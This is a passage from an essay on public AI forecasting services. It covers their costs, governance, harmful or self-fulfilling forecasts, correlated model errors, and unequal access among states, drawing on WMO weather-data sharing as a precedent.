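| Tools | Ask private questions and add private data | A model and computing power |
| Models | Forecast without a supplier's permission | A scaffold and computing power |

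Publishing forecasts helps the most people, but a ministry preparing sanctions can't put its question on a public list without revealing its plans. Open tools would let the ministry ask in private. They would also let criminals do so, and nobody can recall a model or program once people have downloaded it. Openly released forecasting models already exist, so the operators of a new service would mainly have to decide whether to release a better one.

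The reasoning behind a forecast is probably the best thing to publish with it. In the FutureSearch proposal, readers could trace every important claim to its source and see which searches for contrary evidence found none. Explaining a forecast this thoroughly uses computing power that could otherwise improve its accuracy. Traders in prediction markets have no reason to make that trade-off, because they earn money only by being right. A public service might accept slightly less accurate forecasts if the explanations helped officials notice, for example, that a forecast depended on last year's budget.

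### Which questions, and how often

People don't necessarily ask the questions on which a public forecast would do the most good. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a free tool that had made 300 predictions, most of them about British and American politics. Others were local, such as how house prices would change within a kilometre of one place. Metaculus has a tool, Autocast, that lets users ask any question they like. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, a livestream about Autocast, Hanania asked about a war between the United States and China. A public service could let users propose some questions and choose the rest by asking hospitals, councils and courts what they have to decide.

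Harford notes that AI forecasts interest rates no better than the market, whose forecast is already public, so a public forecasting service would gain little by covering them. Conditional forecasts would be more useful. The startup Cassi says it already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, so a public service without them would lack some forecasts that paying clients value.

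Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one of the possible policies is carried out. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with the strategy game Freeciv, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision causes. A game is much simpler than a country, but the test could show whether AI forecasters do worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones in the same game.

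AI progress is a risky subject for a first public service, even though the FutureSearch proposal concentrates on it, because human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this among their failures. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow from that assumption.

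The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a public dashboard on which several frontier models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. Such forecasts are nearly impossible to score. The Institute reports that experts give an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030. If one forecaster says 0.3%, another says 3%, and nothing happens, their Brier scores on that question differ by less than 0.001. Readers can use the dashboard to see how events change the models' estimates, but a good record on elections doesn't show that the models are accurate about catastrophes.

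The service could update urgent questions more often than others. Updating 10,000 questions weekly takes 520,000 forecasts a year. Updating 500 urgent questions daily, 2,500 weekly and 7,000 monthly would take only 396,500. On that schedule, a forecast about a possible blockade would never be more than a day old, while one about next year's school enrolment could be updated monthly.

### What it would cost

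Alexander's forecast about colds cost him $8 in credits. At that price, updating forecasts on 10,000 questions every week would take 520,000 forecasts a year and cost about $4.2 million. A single forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000, and at that rate the same money would buy at most about 400. If FutureSearch's own cost is the dollar or two per forecast that its chief executive claims, a non-profit service could make all 520,000 for between $0.5 million and $1 million.

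The forecasts are only part of the cost. Astral Codex Ten offers $3,000 in prizes for suggesting about 35 contest questions, or about $86 each. If questions stay open for six months on average, keeping 10,000 open means writing 20,000 a year. Somebody also has to decide how each question turned out, check some of the forecasts, license data and publicize the results. In the table, staff cost $60 an hour, and the amounts for data and outreach are guesses.

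| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 520,000 at $8 | $4.16 million |
| Writing questions | 20,000 at $86 | $1.71 million |
| Deciding outcomes | 20,000 at ten minutes each | $0.20 million |
| Checking forecasts | 1 in 100, at half an hour each | $0.16 million |
| Data licences | A few specialised sources | $1.00 million |
| Outreach | As much as on forecasts | $4.16 million |
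| Total | | $11.39 million |

AI could write most of the questions for much less than $86 each, with people checking them. The cost of outreach is harder to cut. The FutureSearch proposal compares outreach to the drug industry, which spends more on sales and marketing than on research. The total is still small for a government, and the service would pay for itself if it helped avoid one $12 million mistake a year.

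Answering everybody's personal questions would be far more expensive. At $8 per question, answering one question a week for a million people would cost $416 million a year. A new forecast for one user also takes computing power that another user could have used, so it becomes a public good only once the service publishes it. Flahavan keeps his tool free by limiting it to a small, cheap model that does little searching. A public service could avoid much of the cost by first checking whether it had already answered a similar question.

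### Who pays and who governs

Traders won't pay for published forecasts, because information they pay for makes them money only while others lack it. Subscriptions would bring in money but exclude anyone who didn't subscribe, and an AI company that supplied forecasts for free would have a stake in many of the answers. The FutureSearch proposal therefore recommends grants made solely to find out what is true. Its author hopes to receive such grants, but the reasoning holds for any supplier. Grant-makers can have agendas too, so the rules have to prevent funders from influencing the forecasts.

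A supplier that slanted one forecast in a hundred would hardly damage its average score, so a good record doesn't prove that it is honest. It could even mislead readers without changing its system, by running the same question many times and publishing only the forecast it prefers. If the runs have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, the highest of 20 will typically be about 9 points above their average. The supplier can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing all of them. The choice of questions can also mislead readers, even if every forecast is accurate. For example, a sponsor that sells electric cars might ask only about battery fires in its rivals' models. One body should therefore raise the money, another choose the questions and a third run the system.

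The United States Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the effects of proposed laws, shows that a publicly funded forecaster can earn trust, at least among economists. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it may assume.

He also suggests that people agree on a forecasting method before they know its answers, because afterwards the side the forecasts disfavour has a reason to call the system unreliable. This is still possible on many controversial questions, since nobody yet knows which side the best AI forecasts will favour. For example, two parties that disagree about rent control could choose a set of test questions, agree on the accuracy a system must reach, and promise to give its forecasts some weight if it passes.

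Alexander's own behaviour shows the problem. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that he asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement is spending heavily on. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. After seeing these numbers, he decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, though he may be right.

Cheap forecasts make prior agreement harder to secure, because either party can buy a similar system's forecast on rent control for $8 before signing and refuse to sign if it dislikes the answer. The parties could make this harder by agreeing on a test for future systems, whose forecasts nobody can look up yet. Even then, they can often guess the result, and nobody can force them to keep the promise.

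### What to withhold or delay

A public forecast may help attackers as well as defenders. If the service predicted which night a port would have the fewest guards, smugglers would gain more than anyone else. The service should withhold that forecast, but it could still publish the risk of smuggling in the region, which would help the port plan and give smugglers little they could use. It should also withhold forecasts of when a particular person will be vulnerable. Withholding these forecasts only protects people if other suppliers do the same. Hostile states may also have their own AI forecasters, and Hürriyet Daily News quotes Veselovsky as fearing that Russia or China may have better ones.

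Publishing can also change the outcome. Suppose a region has a 60% chance of a fuel shortage if nobody expects one. Every 10 points in the published forecast persuade enough people to prepare that the chance falls by 5 points. If the service publishes *q*:

Chance of a shortage = 60% − *q*/2

Publishing 60% would reduce the chance of a shortage to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong. The service should publish 40%, the only figure that would still be right after people reacted to it. At least one such figure exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. The service could also publish the 60% as a conditional forecast, the chance of a shortage if nobody prepares. That is more useful to an official deciding whether to prepare.

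Publishing an accurate forecast about a bank can do harm. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of failing if the service publishes nothing, and each percentage point in the published forecast frightens enough customers to add half a point to that chance. The accurate forecast is then 4% (2% plus half of 4%), so publishing it doubles the bank's chance of failing. In this case, the service should give its forecast to the bank's regulator and publish only the risk to banks in general.

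Delaying public release is a poor compromise. If a dozen officials see a forecast on Monday and the public sees it on Friday, the officials could trade on it for four days. Releasing each batch of forecasts to everyone at once, at a time announced in advance, avoids this.

### When everyone reads the same forecast

Suppose 1,000 cities decide how much fuel to store, and each has its own forecaster that is badly wrong one year in twenty. If the errors are independent, about 50 cities run short in a typical year and can buy from the rest. If all 1,000 use one public forecast with the same error rate, there is no shortage in most years, but one year in twenty every city runs short at once.

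Running several AI forecasters helps less than it seems, because models tend to make large errors on the same questions. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

Remaining share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts leaves 64% of a single forecaster's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 60%. The same limit applies to Alexander's market with hundreds of AI agents. Adding a forecaster with different data or human judgment helps more than adding another copy of the same model. The service should also publish how much its forecasters disagree, although close agreement may only mean that they all made the same mistake.

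People may also ignore the service. Alexander points out that clever people still repeat false claims that the AI on their phones would correct. He hopes that years of good forecasts might change this. Forethought recommends finding the person in an organisation who would benefit from adopting the tool, because that person has to risk their reputation to introduce it. The FutureSearch proposal would instead have AI agents find disputed claims online and add forecasts to the discussion. That would reach people who hadn't looked for forecasts, but many might see the forecasts as spam.

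Those who do rely on the service may lose something by no longer making their own forecasts. Harford compares this to having a language model write an essay, which spares the user the thinking that goes into drafting. He cites Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An office can keep some of this benefit by having its staff write down their own probabilities before looking at the public ones. This also makes them less likely to accept the machine's number without thinking, a danger Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

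### Testing whether the lead has narrowed

Private actors can read the public forecast and add what only they know. A hedge fund, for example, could combine it with paywalled data. Suppose the fund has a Brier score of 0.095 and a shipping company has 0.110, so the fund leads by 0.015. The company then adopts the public forecast and improves to 0.100. If the fund learns nothing from the forecast, its lead shrinks to 0.005, which comes from its private data. If the fund also improves, to 0.090, its lead shrinks only to 0.010.

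Better open-weight models can also narrow a lead, so comparing one year with the next wouldn't show what the service had achieved. In a better test, the service would forecast a few thousand new questions, publish its forecasts for a random half and withhold the others until the test ended. The companies and agencies the service is meant to help would forecast all the questions, as would the best private forecaster willing to take part. The test would have to meet Hatch's conditions for a fair contest, except that participants would have the published forecasts for only half the questions. If the private forecaster's lead is smaller on the questions with published forecasts, the service has narrowed it.

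With probabilities near 50%, the test would need about 1,600 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the lead from 0.015 to 0.005. At $8 per question, having one AI forecaster answer all 3,200 would cost about $26,000. A quicker method is to estimate the lead from the average squared difference between the private forecasts and everyone else's. This takes far fewer questions and doesn't require knowing the outcomes, but the estimate can't be trusted if the private forecaster is badly calibrated or has missed something the others know.

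Narrowing the gap in forecast accuracy doesn't help if nobody acts on the forecasts. If a council reads that the chance of flooding is 30% instead of the 10% it had assumed, and still doesn't order sandbags, it is no better prepared. To see whether forecasts change decisions, agencies could record what they intend to do before reading the public forecast and whether they changed their minds afterward.

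When a question has a prediction market, the market price offers another check. If a contract rises from 50 to 58 cents when the service publishes its forecast, a fund that already believed 58% has lost its edge. If the price doesn't move, either traders already knew what was in the forecast or they don't believe it. If forecasts and prices differ on many questions, the outcomes will show whether traders were right to ignore the forecasts.

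## Judging whether states have equal access to forecasts

A public forecasting service would give every government the same numbers, but governments could still be very unequal in what they get out of them. It helps to separate four levels of equality:

1. **The same published forecasts.** Every state can read them at the same time, free of charge.
2. **The same tools.** Every state can put its own questions to an equally good AI forecaster.
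3. **Equal coverage.** The forecaster is about as good at each state's questions as at any other's, including questions that depend on sources in local languages.
4. **Equal ability to act.** Every state can afford the response a forecast calls for and carry it out in time.

### A flood warning in a poor district

Suppose a river runs through the main rice-growing district of a low-income country, and a public service gives a 30% chance of a flood this week.

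At the first level, the country's disaster ministry and a foreign insurance company both see the same 30% figure for the whole district. The ministry would need the same tools as the company to ask whether the road to the hospital will be under water by Thursday.

Coverage depends on local data. If nobody measures the river upstream, the forecaster may have to say 30% every week of the rainy season. On a well-measured river, it might say 80% in one week out of three and 5% in the others. Both sets of forecasts average 30%, but only the second tells the ministry when to evacuate. Meteorologists measure the difference with a skill score:

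Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of always giving the base rate)

Always answering 30% scores 0.21, so the forecaster's skill on the unmeasured river is zero. On the other river, the forecaster scores 0.085, which is a skill of about 60%. To test the third level, an analyst could collect questions from ministries in many countries and compare the forecaster's skill on each country's questions.

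The fourth level is whether people can act on the warning. Suppose a farmer has rice worth $300 in a shed by the river, and moving it to higher ground costs $40. At a 30% chance of losing it all, moving the rice saves $90 on average, so it is worth the $40. If she has only $15 and nobody will lend her the rest, the forecast saves her nothing. By contrast, allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026) describes a tea farmer in Rwanda who heard 48 hours ahead that heavy rain was coming and had time to reinforce her terraces, clear her water channels and store her dried leaves.

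Rich states can fail at this level too. Luxembourg's floods of July 2021 were its most damaging disaster on record. In *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, Da Costa (2026) reports that he and his colleagues reconstructed the scientific warnings and the official response, and found that there had been warnings. He argues that in warning systems like Luxembourg's, officials can order evacuations or close roads only after the danger crosses a formal threshold, and by then it is often too late.

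### How states came to share weather data

Weather is the best precedent for sharing forecasts, because states have exchanged weather observations for well over a century. This exchange nearly collapsed in the 1990s. Zillman (2019) describes this first-hand in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*. He represented Australia at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, and later became WMO president.

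From the mid-1980s, several governments wanted their weather services to earn money, and services that had cooperated closely began to compete and restrict their data. At WMO's 1995 congress, a group of delegates worked for weeks to find a compromise. When the president put their text to the full congress on 21 June, nobody objected.

The compromise, Resolution 40, divides weather data into essential and additional data. Members "shall" provide essential data without charge or conditions. These include readings from ground stations every six hours, reports from ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, and severe weather warnings. Members "should" also provide additional data, but they may limit its resale abroad. If a recipient ignores those limits, the supplier may cut off the additional data. The resolution provides no such penalty for essential data, though it recognises each government's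 right to choose what it releases.

Resolution 40 didn't cover river data, which had a separate 1999 resolution. The Unified Data Policy (WMO, 2021) brought data on weather, rivers, oceans, ice and several other fields under one set of rules. It kept the two tiers but renamed them core and recommended data. It also warns that international exchange can't last without reciprocity.

These rules mostly concern the data that go into forecasts. ECMWF (2025), which has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, went further and opened the forecasts themselves. Since 1 October 2025, anyone may reuse its entire catalogue of real-time forecasts, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. But even at the first level, a weather service with money still gets more detail, sooner. The free forecasts have a resolution of 25 kilometres, and users who want the rest of the catalogue may have to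 pay for delivery. ECMWF planned to add free forecasts at 9 kilometres later in 2026, two hours after paying users get theirs. One square of the 25-kilometre grid covers nearly eight squares of the 9-kilometre grid, so the coarser forecasts can miss a narrow valley.

### What AI weather models changed

A traditional weather model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather and then needs far less computing power for each forecast. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model could forecast ten days of global weather in under a minute on a single machine. ECMWF now runs an AI system alongside its physics-based one, and its *Open data* offers part of both systems' output for free. In May 2026 ECMWF added its first operational AI forecasts of ocean waves.

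A poor country's weather service can therefore run a global model without owning a supercomputer, which brings the second level of equality much closer. But an AI model still has to start from observations of today's weather, and those remain very uneven. According to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than the whole of Africa. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* (2026) reports that the share of WMO members supplying data from at least one station that meets the standard for the WMO's basic global network rose from 37% in 2023 to 52% in 2025.

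An AI forecaster of political events also gives poor answers about places that hardly anyone reports on. Cheap computing lets a small state ask as many questions as it likes, but doesn't make up for sparse reporting on its provinces.

### Who still lacks warnings or can't use them

The UN's Early Warnings for All initiative aims to protect everyone with a warning system by the end of 2027. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) lists 119 countries that reported a system covering several kinds of hazard, but only 43% of small island developing states had reported one. By November 2026 the total was 136, or 70% of countries, and small island states still had the lowest coverage.

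Disaster death rates were 6.1 times higher in countries with limited warning systems than in countries with more complete ones. Warnings surely account for some of this difference, but countries that can pay for good warning systems also tend to have stronger houses and better hospitals.

Many people who do receive a warning take no action. Down To Earth's *One in three people unable to act on disaster warnings* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories. Among adults in low-income countries who had been through a disaster in the previous five years, 64% had received a warning, compared with 84% in richer countries. Of those warned in low-income countries, 48% took protective action, while the figure for all countries was 64%. Multiplying the shares shows how many people were both warned and acted:

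| Low-income countries | Received a warning | Acted, of those warned | Warned and acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64% | 48% | 31% |
| If warnings reached as many people as in richer countries | 84% | 48% | 40% |
| If people acted as often as the world average | 64% | 64% | 41% |
| Both | 84% | 64% | 54% |

Helping people act on warnings would therefore do about as much good as closing the whole gap in warnings. This assumes that newly warned people would act as often as those who already get warnings. The article describes the people who did nothing as unable to act, but some may have judged that they didn't need to.

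Helping people act early can be fairly cheap. In 2025, aid schemes that release money when a forecast crosses an agreed level reached 9.6 million people with $119.9 million, or about $12.50 each.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

Unlike a storm, a military plan can change in response to a forecast. For example, a general who reads that his offensive has an 80% chance of starting on Monday can wait until Thursday.

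States also have good reasons to share weather data, and those reasons don't apply to political data. Weather crosses borders, so each country needs its neighbours' observations to forecast its own rain, and sharing a temperature reading usually does it no harm. Governments rarely hide weather data in peacetime, but a government planning an invasion wants to hide the data that would most help others forecast it.

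Weather forecasters can also check their forecasts every day in thousands of places. If one country's service started publishing worse forecasts, others would notice within weeks. Coups and wars are too rare for anyone to notice worse forecasts of them that quickly.

The comparison works best for subjects where states share an interest and nobody gains much by hiding the facts, such as epidemics and failed harvests. Food prices are a harder case because governments react to forecasts. If a public forecast of a poor rice harvest leads exporting countries to ban exports, importers will face a worse shortage than the harvest alone would have caused.

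### Equal forecasts, unequal benefits

London Business School's *Collaborative AI approach is essential for the greater good* uses the term "foresight gap" for the distance between knowing about a risk and being able to act on it. In parts of East Africa, AI tools increasingly predict rainfall and crop failure. Multinational food companies use the predictions to buy elsewhere, while many small farmers have no irrigation or credit to help them respond. After the 2022 floods in Pakistan, global retailers moved their orders, but smaller suppliers lost months of work and income.

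A shared forecast can make the weaker party worse off. Suppose a foreign clothing company buys shirts from a factory in the flood district. The company reads that the chance of a flood is 30% and moves its order to another country. The factory loses the order, although there was a 70% chance of no flood. London Business School suggests that companies using AI to avoid such risks should help their suppliers adapt. The clothing company could keep its order there and pay the factory to move its stock upstairs. The article gives examples but no measurements, so we can't tell how much AI has widened the gap so far.

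States may be short of judgment as well as money. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, separates prediction, which gives the probability of each outcome, from judgment, which decides how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose opening a dam now would waste irrigation water worth $2 million but prevent a possible flood that would do $10 million of damage. The ministry should open the dam if the chance of a flood exceeds 20%. The forecaster supplies the chance of a flood, but the ministry has to estimate the two dollar amounts and decide how to count the lives of people downstream, which two ministries with identical forecasts can do very differently.

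Whether AI narrows or widens the gap depends on what the weaker party lacks. Agrawal and colleagues compare two studies. In a call centre, AI helped novices solve 34% more problems per hour but hardly helped experienced staff, because it supplied predictions that novices couldn't make. In a university debating competition, AI made the better debaters 12% more likely to win but did little for the weaker ones, who were worse at choosing among its suggestions. By analogy, a ministry that knows its own dams and villages well but has no forecasters could catch up quickly, while one that also lacks experienced officials could fall further behind. Both studies are about individuals, though, and their findings may not apply to governments.

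A government can also have excellent forecasts while its citizens have none. In *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Hantula, Vahti and colleagues at the Finnish public fund Sitra set out four rights, adapted from the communication scholar Hannu Nieminen:

- access to truthful information about how companies develop AI and how people use it
- the skills to understand it
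- a say in decisions about it
- freedom to form opinions without coercion or manipulation

These are rights of people in a democratic society, and the framework doesn't set out what states owe one another. But it suggests a test that the four levels leave out, which is whether the people a forecast affects have a say in which questions the service answers. Rice farmers might care more about the date of a flood than about the expected damage to the national economy.

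### Relying on a foreign forecaster

Most governments would have to get their AI forecasts from a company in another country. This would expose them to risks that a comparison of accuracy doesn't reveal.

The supplier or its government could cut off access, most likely during a dispute, when the forecasts matter most. The damage depends on the ministry's backup. If the ministry switched to the same scaffold around an open-weight model four months behind, its forecasts would typically shift by about 7 points. That is bearable if staff have already set up the backup and practised with it. A ministry with no backup and no forecasters of its own would have to go back to guessing.

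**Bias.** A supplier's forecasts may be skewed to favor its home country. Suppose that country threatens a tariff unless the ministry's government drops a tax. The tariff would cost the government $100 million and dropping the tax would cost it $40 million, so it should refuse if the chance of the tariff is below 40%. If the true chance is 30% but the forecast is 60%, the government gives in and is $10 million worse off on average. The ministry can protect itself by getting a second forecast from a supplier in a country with no stake in the tax.

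**Disclosure.** A supplier can learn what a government is worried about from its ministry's questions, just as a laboratory could learn about a competitor from bankers' questions. Conditional questions can reveal even more. For example, "How will our neighbour react if we close the border on 3 March?" includes the plan and its date. The ministry could hide each real question among 19 plausible false ones, but at $8 per forecast, one useful answer would then cost $160. It could also leave out sensitive background, but the forecast would be less accurate.

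Three remedies deal with these risks in different ways:

| Remedy | Withdrawal | Bias | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National system, trained at home | No foreign supplier can cut it off | The state's own government may slant it | Questions stay in the country |
| Open-weight model on the state's own computers | Nobody can recall the copy, but its developer may stop releasing new ones | The developer's bias remains | Questions stay at home, but web searches may reveal them |
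| Jointly governed service | A treaty can guarantee members' access | Members can inspect the system | The service's staff see the questions |

Few states could train a base model close to the best ones, so a fully national system is realistic only for the largest or richest. Almost any state that can hire a few engineers could run an open-weight model. But even if a ministry runs the model on its own computers, each query to a foreign search engine reveals part of the question. For its most sensitive questions, the ministry would have to search a stored copy of the news, which would make its forecasts of fast-moving events somewhat less accurate.

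ECMWF shows that states can own a forecasting service together. Sharing an AI forecasting service would also be affordable, since the public service costed earlier at $11.4 million a year would cost each state about $325,000 if 35 states split the bill equally. But ECMWF's members have little to hide from one another about the weather. They would probably trust a joint AI service with questions about harvests, but not with questions about each other.

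A government can combine these remedies. It could use a joint service for hazards and food supplies, rent the best foreign forecaster for questions that reveal nothing sensitive, and keep an open-weight model for questions that involve secrets.

### What governments have offered

Governments have made firm commitments to share forecasts only for natural hazards. Besides the WMO rules, there is Early Warnings for All, which has raised about $2 billion since 2022 and is supporting about 160 countries. Guterres wants that money to pay for everything from weather forecasting to volunteers knocking on doors. The Pacific's tsunami warnings show how well such sharing can work. After an earthquake off Russia in July 2025, a regional centre sent its first messages within ten minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador evacuated more than 2,300 in the Galápagos hours before the waves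 arrived.

Proposals to share AI are much more general. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, while the American government's AI Action Plan called for exporting American AI systems to allies and partners. The following month, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. A country that gained chips, models or training from these efforts could use them to build an AI forecaster, but none of the efforts entitles it to another state's forecasts of wars, elections or prices.

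### Whether every state should have the same forecasts

The case for equal access is strongest where the people most at risk have the least information. In low-income countries, 31% of adults had experienced a disaster in the previous five years, about twice the share in high-income countries, and they were less likely to get a warning. Sharing an existing forecast with another country costs almost nothing. Equal access could also prevent some miscalculations between governments, since two sides that expect the same result from a war have one less reason to fight it.

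Deterrence is the best argument for letting some states keep a lead. Suppose a state planning an attack would gain 10 if the attack came as a surprise and lose 20 if it didn't. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of surprise exceeds two-thirds. If the defender's AI forecaster detects half of all such plans in time, the planner expects to lose 5 and doesn't attack. But if the planner has the same forecaster, it can enter each of its plans and choose the one to which the forecaster assigns the lowest probability. If this raises the chance of surprise to 90%, the planner expects to gain 7 and attacks.

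This argument assumes that the state with the lead only wants to defend itself. An aggressor could use a lead to find the plan its victim is least likely to foresee, and other states can't easily tell an aggressor from a defender. The argument also applies only to forecasts of attacks, since keeping other forecasts secret, such as those of floods, doesn't deter an invasion.

Governments also keep forecasts secret to protect their sources, since even a sudden jump in a published probability could reveal a source. A government can reduce this risk by running two forecasters, one with access to its secret information and one without, and publishing only the second one's forecasts. Its allies and public would then get less accurate forecasts than its leaders have.

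States could adapt WMO's two tiers to such differences by sharing forecasts of floods, epidemics and harvests without conditions, attaching conditions to others, and leaving out those that depend on secret sources. WMO's members nearly failed to agree on which weather data everyone should have, and agreeing on a list that included forecasts of elections and wars would be much harder.
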